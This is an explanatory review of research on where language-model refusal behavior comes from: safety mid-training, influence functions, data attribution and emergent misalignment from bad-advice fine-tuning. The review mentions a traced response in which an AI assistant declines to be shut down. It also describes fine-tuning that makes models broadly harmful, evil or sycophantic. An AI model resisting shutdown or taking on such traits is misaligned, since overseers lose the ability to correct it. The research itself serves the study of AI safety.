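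In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B on XSTest. It refused 56.3 percent of the unsafe prompts and 5.5 percent of the safe ones. Wang and colleagues also found 1,800 documents in the model's pretraining and mid-training data with a paragraph that begins with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The mid-training data also includes part of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, so this base model may have trained on ordinary safety examples. If it did, the two explanations are more similar than they seem, because the model still learned to refuse from examples of refusal, but before fine-tuning.

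A researcher could test this by editing those documents and retraining the model. Wang and colleagues did this for a different behavior. They replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a mid-training dataset and trained a model on it. When instructed to "Think duck duck goose", the model answered 17 percent of a set of math problems correctly, compared with 6 percent for a model trained on the unedited data. They did not try a similar edit on the refusals.

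A base model can also seem to refuse because it is unable to help. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model refused every harmful request in Hausa, but it was also unhelpful on 74.4 percent of the harmless ones. Inability cannot be the main explanation for Olmo or for the models that Kissane and colleagues tested, because they refused very few harmless requests.

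### What the safety examples add

Fine-tuned models make mistakes that latent knowledge does not explain. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also had GPT-4o rewrite these requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to retrieve the documents legally.

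Before fine-tuning, the model refused 3.6 percent of these harmless rewrites. After fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and general instructions, it refused 71.4 percent of them, and 45.4 percent of paraphrases that kept fewer of the original details. The model had evidently learned to associate refusal with harmless parts of its training requests.

In a related test, the fine-tuned model refused 95.8 percent of grade-school math problems. If fine-tuning had only activated the model's existing knowledge of harm, it should not have caused refusals of arithmetic. Xue and colleagues then replaced the roughly 22,000 general instructions in the mixture with 248 harmless examples based on the rewrites. Refusals of math problems fell to 1.0 percent, while the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from about 1 to 8 percent. A few hundred well-chosen examples therefore greatly changed which requests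 the model refused.

The wording of Kim and Kim's 256 safety examples also affected how many harmless requests their Llama model answered. It answered only 39 percent of XSTest's harmless requests when each training response began with a refusal phrase and then explained the harm, but 80 percent when the responses left out the refusal phrase and named the specific action that was harmful. Every version of the examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests, as one would expect if it already recognized them.

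### One direction inside the network

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and a *direction* is a particular pattern across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one direction in each chat model it studied was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. This well-known finding doesn't necessarily mean that refusal comes from a few examples.

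Later research suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction, although the directions shared a common core. Research reviewed in *Minionese* (2026) suggests that many directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

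Even if a single direction controlled every refusal, we could infer little from that about how many training examples mattered. "Necessary" and "sufficient" describe activations here. Suppose 1,000 safety examples each contribute a thousandth of the direction's final strength. Deleting any 50 would weaken it by only 5 percent, so refusal would be concentrated inside the network but spread evenly over the data. In real training, the effects of examples don't simply add, but a thousand similar requests with similar refusals could easily strengthen the same internal pattern.

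Some of that pattern may also have existed before the safety training. In the Gemma and Qwen models, Kissane and colleagues found that the same direction governed refusal in the base and chat versions, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. The match was much poorer in LLaMA 1. Its pretraining data didn't include ChatGPT's refusals, so fine-tuning may have had to build more of the mechanism, but LLaMA 1 was also a less capable model, which could explain the difference too.

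### Teaching safety before fine-tuning

If earlier training contributes to refusal, developers can design it to contribute more. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), attacks succeeded 44 percent of the time against a base model with ordinary pretraining, and 11 percent of the time against one whose pretraining included safety measures.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, labeled pretraining text by inserting a short safety judgment after every passage of up to about 100 words. They then fine-tuned the model on responses with similar judgments. It correctly identified 91.2 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4 percent for a model that saw the judgments only in fine-tuning. Attacks also succeeded less often against the model with labeled pretraining text. The labels made little difference for plainly worded harmful requests, which almost never succeeded even against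 a model with ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning.

Another experiment by Li, Tang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to trace knowledge about harm to particular documents. They trained small models on text about an invented world of drugs and their effects. They removed all statements that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it, but kept ordinary warnings that a drug has that effect. Under one type of attack, the model still gave harmful answers 30.6 percent of the time, because it had inferred the missing statements from the warnings. Removing the warnings as well nearly eliminated such answers, but also reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

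Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether early safety training reduces the need for safety examples in fine-tuning, in *Safety Mid-Training*. They collected about 185,000 prompts, 23 percent of them unsafe. For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document about the task, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering, followed by its reasoning and a final answer. For unsafe prompts, the final answer was a refusal or a safe alternative. Another model filtered out poor results, and the base model trained on the rest, about 200 million tokens. This training cut the average attack success rates of three Qwen3 base models from 25.4–34.1 percent to 4.9–8.4 percent and also improved their scores on general benchmarks.

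Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 examples, either half safety and half general or all general. For comparison, they did the same with models that had no added early safety training, models trained on the *Safety Pretraining* data, and models trained on data from *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 project by Tice and colleagues that added text about well-behaved AI systems. The table shows the attack success rates after fine-tuning.

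| Early safety training | 1.7B: half safety | 1.7B: general only | 4B: half safety | 4B: general only | 8B: half safety | 8B: general only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 17.2% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| Safety Pretraining data | 12.4% | 37.1% | 7.7% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| Alignment Pretraining data | 12.3% | 28.0% | 7.3% | 14.5% | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| Safety Mid-Training | 8.9% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

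After safety mid-training, leaving the safety examples out of fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by only about two percentage points with one dataset. Mid-training was not enough by itself with the other two datasets, which were both several times larger, and the rate rose by 7 to 25 points. Mid-training also helped when reinforcement learning followed it. Leaving safety prompts and rewards out of reinforcement learning lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's safety score by 1.4 points with mid-training and by 13.2 points without it.

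The models with no added early training test the latent-knowledge explanation. Fine-tuning them only on general examples, with reasoning the models had written themselves, lowered the attack success rate from 34.1 to 13.6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 25.4 to 11.6 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the reasoning instead, the rates fell only to 29.1 and 20.4 percent. General training can apparently bring out safer behavior without safety examples, but it doesn't do so reliably.

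Mid-training succeeded, but the models still needed safety examples. The mid-training set had about 43,000 unsafe prompts, more than eight times the number of safety examples in the half-safety fine-tuning set. The attack success rate stayed high when Zhao and colleagues left all the unsafe prompts out of mid-training, and fell to zero when they used only unsafe prompts, though over-refusal then rose sharply. So the dependence on safety examples had largely moved from fine-tuning to mid-training, where an audit of the fine-tuning data would miss it. Because Zhao and colleagues varied the share of unsafe prompts rather than removing specific ones, their results do not show whether any particular examples were necessary.

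## How do researchers estimate which training examples caused a behavior?

The direct way to find out whether a training example caused a behavior is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every example takes far too much computation, so researchers usually estimate the result from a single trained model. These estimates often identify relevant examples, but they don't reliably predict the effect of retraining, and they can make a large group of similar examples look unimportant.

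### Retraining without each example

In *leave-one-out retraining*, a researcher trains one model on all the data and another on all but one example, then compares how the two behave. She repeats this for every example. The Tülu 3 fine-tuning set would require more than 939,000 extra training runs.

Even with unlimited computing power, leave-one-out results would be hard to interpret, because training involves some randomness and the effect of one example among a million could easily disappear in that noise. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note this problem in *Under the Influence* and warn that leave-one-out results also tend to miss the combined effect of a group of examples. For instance, if a set of refusals were interchangeable, each would score zero.

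Researchers can instead train a separate model on each of many random subsets of the data, then fit a formula that predicts a model's behavior from the list of examples in its training set. This still takes too many training runs for a large model.

### From one example's weight to the model's behavior

Researchers use influence functions to calculate how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. The technique comes from statistics in the 1970s. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

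Call the training examples *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, and call the model's parameters, which are its weights, θ. The loss *L*(*z*, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts example *z*. For a language model, it is the sum of −log(probability) over the correct tokens. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that make the average loss as small as possible:

*J*(θ) = (1/*n*) × [*L*(*z*₁, θ) + … + *L*(*z*ₙ, θ)]

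Now give one example, *z*ₘ, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimizes *J*(θ) + ε *L*(*z*ₘ, θ).

Setting ε to zero gives the original model. Setting ε to −1/*n* removes the example by cancelling its share of the average.

To find how far the parameters move, we need the gradient, written ∇. It is a list with one slope per parameter, showing how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so

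∇*J*(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

*H* (dθ̂/dε) + ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ̂).

*H* is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. The Hessian records how the slope of the average training loss with respect to each parameter changes as each parameter changes. The example's gradient acts like a push on the parameters and the Hessian like stiffness, so the same push moves the parameters less in directions where the average training loss curves more sharply.

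The last step is from parameters to behavior. Let *f*(θ) be a number that measures the behavior. By the chain rule, the influence of *z*ₘ on it is

*I*(*z*ₘ) = ∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ (dθ̂/dε) = −∇*f*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*ₘ, θ̂).

The ᵀ means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. A positive score means that extra weight on the example strengthens the behavior. The predicted effect of removing the example is −*I*(*z*ₘ)/*n*.

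### A model with one parameter

A small case shows that this works well for one example but poorly for many. Suppose the training data are 900 zeros and 100 ones, and the model has a single parameter θ, which is also its prediction. With the loss *L* = ½(*z* − θ)², the best prediction is the average, 0.1.

The gradient of the loss for one example is θ − *z*, or −0.9 when the example is a one. The second derivative is 1, so *H* = 1. The behavior is the prediction, so *f*(θ) = θ and its slope is also 1. The influence of one such example is therefore 0.9, and the formula predicts that removing it will change the prediction by −0.9/1,000, or −0.0009. Retraining without it lowers the prediction from 0.1 to 99/999, or about 0.0991, so the estimate is almost exactly right.

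Removing all 100 ones leaves only zeros, so the prediction falls by 0.1, to zero. The 100 separate estimates add up to only 0.09 because each assumes the parameter resists change as much as it does with all 1,000 examples, when only 900 remain.

The error is much worse for the larger group. Removing a single zero raises the prediction by about 0.0001, so the estimates for all 900 zeros add up to 0.09. But removing all of them raises the prediction to 1, an increase of 0.9, which is ten times the estimate.

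The examples labeled 1 are the only reason the prediction is above zero, yet each accounts for less than 1 percent of it. A researcher looking through the scores for an important example would find none. Safety data could look the same, with thousands of examples that each have a tiny score, even though the model would not behave safely without them as a group.

### Turning refusal into a number

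Refusing is a yes-or-no event, but the derivation needs an *f* that changes smoothly with the parameters. Grosse and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen response:

*f*(θ) = log *p*(response | request; θ)

Researchers can study refusal by pairing a harmful request with a response such as "I can't help with that" and looking for training examples that make this response more likely. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses only the opening words "I can't", which begin about 88 percent of refusals.

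The choice of *f* affects what the scores mean. An example may make "I can't" more likely because it teaches the model to refuse, or just because it contains the same contraction. Sindlinger and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing two responses that differ only in the property of interest. They subtract an example's influence on the wrong response from its influence on the right one. For refusal, the wrong response could be a helpful answer to the same harmful request. They studied four grammatical patterns rather than refusal, and for two of them the correct response alone was not enough to find the relevant training sentences.

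Researchers can also score training examples by their influence on a model's undesirable responses, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do in *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*. A positive score means that an example makes the bad response more likely, so useful safety examples should have negative scores.

### Why large models need an approximation

The Hessian is the main obstacle. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 sextillion entries, too many to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single minimum, but developers usually stop training a language model before that point. Many different settings of the weights may also fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse.

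Grosse and colleagues therefore replace *H* with *G* + λ*I*. *G* is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related table that never has negative curvature. The λ*I* term, called damping, adds a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of *G* so that the sum always has an inverse.

*G* is as large as *H*, so researchers approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). This method treats the network's layers as independent, so each layer has its own block of *G*. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block using two tables of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A computer can easily break these two tables down into separate directions, measure the curvature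 along each direction, and divide by it.

Researchers then calculate the correction once per test response. But they still need a gradient for every training example they score, and computing these for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. In most of their experiments, Grosse and colleagues searched a sample of at least 10 million sequences. In others, they first used word matching to select 10,000 candidates, which biases the search toward sequences that share words with the response.

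Zhang and colleagues object that EK-FAC makes the scores less accurate by treating each layer separately and the tokens of a text as independent. The criticism about tokens is only partly fair, because Grosse and colleagues use the full gradient of each text when measuring the curvature.

They also studied only pretrained models, so their scores cannot show why a finished assistant refused. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the calculation to trace a fine-tuned model's outputs back to its pretraining data. This could help test whether refusal draws on knowledge from pretraining, but the largest model in the paper has about 3 billion parameters.

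### Cheaper scores

The simplest shortcut, called *gradient similarity*, is to leave out the Hessian. The score then depends only on whether training on the example would push the parameters in the direction that makes the test response more likely. *Follow the Gradient* makes this practical for large datasets by using only the last four blocks of the network and storing 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. Processing the whole Tülu 3 fine-tuning set took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

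They argue that a curvature correction is unnecessary because they only need to rank the examples, not predict how much each one matters. But the correction can change the ranking, because in a network with many parameters it shrinks some directions more than others. Grosse and colleagues found that gradient similarity matched their reference calculation less well than EK-FAC did, and that its top-ranked sequences had no noticeable connection to the test response. Gradient similarity was also the weakest of the three gradient methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compared.

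Gradient similarity can still detect connections that don't show in the text. *Follow the Gradient* studied two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. It compared the gradients of their harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher for similarity than a secure one 86.5 percent of the time in one model and 60.4 percent in the other, compared with 50 percent by chance.

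Other methods start from a concept instead of a particular response. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, take a direction *v* in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as the direction a probe uses to detect it. They then define the behavior as the strength of that direction:

*f*(θ) = *v*ᵀ*a*(*x*; θ)

where *a*(*x*; θ) is the list of activations for test input *x*. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. By dropping the Hessian and then a second matrix, which links activations on the test input to those on the training example, they arrive at two much faster methods based on probes. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples, not counting the curvature calculation that influence functions and Concept Influence need first.

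| Method | What a high score means | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Extra weight on the example would make the test response more likely | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Extra weight on the example would strengthen the trait's direction | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | The example's response shows more of the trait than the model's own response | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | The example shows the trait strongly | 57 seconds |

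At these rates, scoring the Tülu 3 set would take almost 13 days with an influence function and about 15 hours with Vector Filter. But the fast methods do not measure whether a behavior depends on a given example. If a probe detects refusal, Vector Filter will give high scores to examples that contain refusals, even if there are a thousand interchangeable ones and the model would still refuse without any one of them.

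Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, rather than refusal. They fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as incorrect medical advice, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Concept Influence reduced the traits most effectively. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the training data looked nothing like the test, for example when errors in math problems had made a model "evil". Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradient methods for such cases and probes when the training data and the test are similar.

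A language model can also read each training example and score it directly. This requires no access to the trained model, but the score reflects the text rather than its effect on the parameters. This method should find refusals easily, but it would struggle with examples that look harmless but weaken safety. It also can't identify which of several thousand refusals could have been left out without making the trained model less safe.

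### Attributing a simplified model of refusal

In June 2026, Habibi and colleagues applied a more elaborate method to refusal. They built a simple formula that predicts when a model refuses, then calculated how each training example would change that formula, rather than how it affects one response.

They began with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and used a sparse autoencoder to separate its activations into 12,288 features. They kept the 75 that differed most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. Many had recognizable subjects, such as violent scenes or stereotypes about religious groups. They then fitted a weight for each feature, so that the weighted sum predicted the log probability of "I can't". If *X* holds the feature values for each test request and *Y* the log probabilities, the weights are

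*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*,

where λ keeps the weights from becoming too large.

Next, they took 200 training pairs: 100 harmful requests with refusals, from the dataset Bianchi and colleagues used, and 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair, they updated the model with a single training step, measured how *X* and *Y* changed, and used this to estimate the change in the weights, Δ*W*. The pair's overall score is the sum of Δ*W* × *W* over all 75 features, which is positive if the pair strengthens the existing pattern.

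This shows side effects that don't appear in a single score. For example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog raised the weight of the feature for violent scenes, as expected, but it also raised the weight of a feature for religious and ethnic groups and lowered the weight of one for questions about copyright.

The formula barely predicts refusal. On a mixed test of harmful and harmless requests, it was right 69.6 percent of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0 percent of the time. It beat the baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful requests, with 63.9 percent against 50 percent. Some of the weights are also misleading. In five of six versions of the formula, the feature with the largest weight toward refusal was more active when the model was less likely to refuse. Habibi and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide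 to the model, so any attribution based on it is at least as rough.

Habibi and colleagues also tried using the method to clean the training data. Human reviewers looked at the pairs whose main effect fell on an unrelated feature and removed those that seemed a poor match. Training on the remaining pairs gave 84.0 percent accuracy on 200 test requests, compared with 79.5 percent for training on all 200 pairs, a difference of nine requests. The original model had scored 85.0 percent before any training on these pairs. The researchers did not test removing the same number of pairs at random, so the gain may have come simply from training on fewer examples or from a different balance of refusals and helpful answers.

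### Do the scores predict what retraining would show?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, conclude that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two chat models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Attacks on the Llama model succeeded 90.48 percent of the time after training on the largest mixture, compared with 0.48 percent after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group caused the increase.

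Influence functions should have given the harmful training examples the top scores. When half the training examples were harmful, the three gradient methods tested on the Llama model ranked a harmful one first at least 92.5 percent of the time, but when only 8 percent were harmful, they did so at most 7.3 percent of the time. For a response about insider trading, one method ranked an example about recycling paper first. A simple comparison of the model's activations on the response with its activations on each training example found a harmful example 97.7 percent of the time.

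Redundancy might explain some of this. Removing one harmful example might change very little when 19 similar ones remain, so a low score could be correct. But redundancy would not explain why an example about recycling scored higher. The choice of methods may matter more, since Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test EK-FAC. They argue that the approximation itself is unreliable in large models, because damping can outweigh the curvature, so that the scores reflect little more than gradient similarity.

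Another of their arguments is less convincing. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters about the same distance, yet only harmful fine-tuning made the model unsafe, so they conclude that changes in parameters don't reliably predict changes in behavior. But an influence function multiplies the change in parameters by the gradient of the behavior, so its estimate depends on direction as well as distance. Two changes of the same size can have completely different effects if their directions differ.

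Grosse and colleagues defend influence functions but accept that the scores match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. They say the scores instead approximate how the trained model would respond to extra weight on an example if it had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also interprets influence as a response to extra weight rather than a direct prediction of retraining. This interpretation makes the method easier to justify but less useful for finding necessary examples, because a high score does not imply that the behavior would be missing from a model that had never seen the example.

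It also changes what counts as a successful test. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against an approximation of that restricted response because retraining would have taken too much computation. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) checks whether compressed scores agree with full EK-FAC scores. Such agreement shows that the compressed method closely reproduces the original's scores, but both methods could be wrong about what retraining would do.

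Sindlinger and colleagues therefore began with behaviors whose source they could confirm. They took small GPT-2 models, removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern from the training data, and retrained them. One pattern involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. In the largest model, accuracy on this pattern fell from 86 to 54 percent, close to chance. They then tested whether influence functions could find the removed sentences, using only cases that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong.

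The results depended heavily on the pattern. For "there are few cars" and similar sentences, up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 35 percent for facts about the world and at most 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself", which an ordinary word-matching method found perfectly. The version based on Kronecker factors, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent. These models are tiny by current standards, and each result comes from a single training run, but the experiment gives good reason to think the scores contain information about causes.

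The experiments by Kowal and colleagues also support the scores, since removing high-scoring examples and retraining reduced the unwanted traits. However, half the examples in each of their datasets were bad, a proportion at which the methods tested by Li, Zhao and colleagues also worked well. Those methods failed at 8 percent, and safety examples make up only about 12 percent of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, which is closer to 8 percent than to half. Success on a half-and-half mixture is therefore weak evidence that the scores would find the important examples in a real dataset.

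### Shared wording and shared cause

An example may score highly because it shares words with the test response, even if it did little to cause the behavior. This is especially likely with refusals, because many use the same stock phrases.

Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to study a response in which an AI assistant declined to be shut down. In their smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the response but had little to do with its meaning. When Kowal and colleagues traced a response about violent revenge, influence functions gave high scores to groups of examples about legal terms and tax relief, apparently because the response also mentioned speech laws and identity checks.

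Larger models seem less prone to this. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result for the shutdown response was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Concept Influence addresses the problem more directly, because it targets a trait instead of a string of words. For the response about revenge, it picked out groups of examples about criminality and historical oppression.

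Shared wording is also sometimes part of the cause. The sentence "the boy hurt his knee" lacks the reflexive in "the boy hurt himself", but it may still help a model learn which pronoun to use. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the high-scoring sentences without the target pattern were partially related to it in this way. Kim and Kim's experiments showed that the refusal phrases in safety examples affect what a model refuses, so a method that ignored wording entirely would miss this effect.

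But some matches are errors. For facts, 22 percent of the top-ranked sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to a step that adjusts for the size of each gradient and so favors very short texts.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that word matching, a simple form of text search, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and does worse on others. Gradient methods can find examples that a similarity search misses, such as a disguised harmful request in a case reported in *LoRIF* (2026).

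### The choice of test questions

Every score depends on which behavior the researcher measures. An example that strongly affects refusals about weapons may have no effect on refusals about fraud, so a list of influential examples based on one request is weak evidence about which examples affect refusal in general.

Habibi and colleagues measured how much the choice of test requests affects the rankings of training examples. When they scored the same 200 training pairs against two overlapping sets of harmful requests, the rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.86. When one set also contained harmless requests, the correlation dropped to between 0.63 and 0.72. The rankings were much less stable when the researchers used only 2,000 test requests.

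One solution is to combine scores over many responses. *Follow the Gradient* does this by averaging each example's similarity to a set of a model's harmful answers. Kowal and colleagues avoid depending on particular responses by using a direction that represents the trait, although someone still has to choose the direction and the test inputs. It may also help to score examples against a model's own responses, since *Follow the Gradient* found that gradients from one model's responses don't always carry over to another's.

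Averaging scores across test requests can hide necessary training examples. If only 3 of 300 test requests concern tracking a former partner, averaging over all 300 shrinks the effect of the training examples behind those three refusals to a hundredth of its size. Training examples behind common refusals would rank highest, and those whose removal would do the most damage could rank near the bottom. To find them, researchers have to score each kind of harm separately.

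## How unevenly is influence spread over the training examples?

Influence is usually spread very unevenly. When researchers score training examples for their effect on a behavior, a small percentage of the examples often accounts for a large share of the total influence, and retraining experiments show that some examples matter more than others. But a small percentage of a training set can still be thousands of examples, and researchers do not seem to have found any broad behavior of a language model that depends on only a handful. The best retraining evidence also concerns harmful behavior rather than refusal.

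### What a heavy tail looks like

Some quantities, such as adult height, cluster around an average, and extreme values are very rare. On a bell curve, about 1 value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the average, and only about 1 in a billion lies more than six above it. Other quantities, such as personal wealth, have a *heavy tail*, meaning very large values are uncommon but frequent enough to make up much of the total.

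In 2023, Grosse and colleagues found heavy tails in the influence scores of a 52-billion-parameter model. They scored more than 5 million training sequences for their influence on each of several responses and examined the 500 highest scores. For most responses, the best fit was a *power law*, in which the frequency of a score *s* above some minimum is proportional to

*s*⁻ᵅ.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. For a response in which an AI assistant declined to be shut down, α was 2.28. With that exponent, doubling the score divides the number of sequences above it by about 2.4, however high the score already is. On a bell curve, doubling from three to six standard deviations above the mean divides the number by more than a million.

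Grosse and colleagues added up all the positive influence scores for each response in a 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1 percent of training sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total, depending on the response, compared with 1 percent if every sequence had the same influence. The real concentration may be higher, because many sequences probably make a response slightly more or less likely in ways that mostly cancel out, and counting only the positive scores inflates the total.

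Even 1 percent of 5 million sequences is 50,000 sequences, and the size of the individual scores also suggests that responsibility is widely shared. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the response by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means that it would raise the probability by about 10 percent. Among the eight responses whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and no sequence reached 1. Before training, any particular response of several words is extremely improbable, so an increase of this size could explain only a small part of how the model learned it. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these responses from many sequences.

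Scores above 1 occur in smaller models. In the 810-million-parameter model, a passage about the band Nickelback scored 2.57 for a comic answer about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada that also mentioned the band. That score corresponds to a thirteenfold increase in the answer's probability, which is still modest given its length.

Grosse and colleagues searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed sequences with even higher scores. They also did not retrain a model without the top sequences to test whether it would lose the behavior.

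### The smallest set that flips a prediction

A more direct way to measure dependence is to look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a model's answer. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, studied this problem for programs that sort texts into categories. For a training set *D* and a test text *x*, the goal is to find

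the smallest *R* such that training on *D* without *R* changes the category of *x*.

If *R* is small, the prediction is fragile, even if the model appears confident. Statisticians similarly check whether a study's conclusion would hold if they dropped a small fraction of its data.

There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 10 examples from 50,000, so trying every possible set is infeasible. Yang and colleagues used influence functions to narrow the search, and for simple classifiers they often found relatively small sets that flipped the prediction.

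*Datamodels* (2022) describes a more compute-intensive search, applied to image classifiers. The researchers retrained a model on many random subsets of the training images and used the results to give every training image a weight for each test image. Removing the images with the largest weights should do the most damage, so they removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained each time, and estimated how many removals it took to make the model misclassify the test image.

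For 20 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, removing 40 of the 50,000 training images (less than 0.1 percent) was enough to change the model's prediction. The best of the other search methods tested gave a number above 600, so the answer depends heavily on the search. A search can miss small sets, so its result is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, and failing to find a small set doesn't prove that none exists.

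Each set is also specific to one test image. The 40 images needed to recognize one photograph of a cat might make no difference to another. The equivalent for a chatbot would be the smallest set of examples that makes it refuse one request, and that set could be small even if refusal in general depended on thousands of examples.

Changing training examples can affect predictions more than deleting them. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabeling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction. Deleting an image only removes evidence, while mislabeling it also adds evidence for the wrong answer, so a prediction can be vulnerable to mislabeling even when many images support it.

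Nobody seems to have measured the smallest decisive set for refusal. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* has the closest test. Out of 64,000 examples, deleting the 1,600 ranked most influential for refusal had no more effect than deleting 1,600 at random. The ranking could have missed a small decisive set. But if refusals are as interchangeable as in the hypothetical set of 1,000, the smallest decisive set would contain about nine-tenths of the refusals.

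### Unequal effects of bad advice

The most thorough retraining experiments on uneven influence concern *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on harmful examples from a narrow domain also becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether all the harmful examples contribute equally to this change.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. In one, a paralegal asks whether learning the programming language Go would help them move into software, and the assistant replies that Go is only for games and recommends a certificate in typewriting. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, ranging from how to put out a pan of burning oil to what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to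 9 for how well it fitted human values, and the researchers counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned.

Paulo and colleagues estimated the influence of every training example on the misaligned answers, removed or kept examples according to their scores, and retrained. They trained 12 times per condition, using four random starting points and three orders of the data.

| Examples used for training | Misaligned answers |
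|---|---|
| All 5,900 | about 45% |
| All but a random 20% | about 45% |
| All but the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| All but the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Only a selected 5% | up to 60% |
| Only a different selected 5% | about 20% |

Removing a random 20 percent of the examples, or 1,180, had almost no effect, so the changes in the next two rows must come from which examples were removed. The number of weight updates does not explain the changes, because the results were almost the same when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to replace the missing ones.

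Removing bad advice can make a model worse, probably because the least influential examples dilute the stronger ones in the full set. A model trained only on the least influential 20 percent still became misaligned, but these examples were less effective at producing harmful behavior than the others. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, ordinary preference pairs seemed to dilute the contrasting ones in much the same way.

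The influence scores also captured more than how harmful an example looked. When Paulo and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that many studies use to judge harmful responses, removing the 20 percent of examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference. In another experiment, they mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, better than influence scores did, yet filtering by influence left the models slightly less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard. The influence scores seem to have picked out the bad examples that did the most damage.

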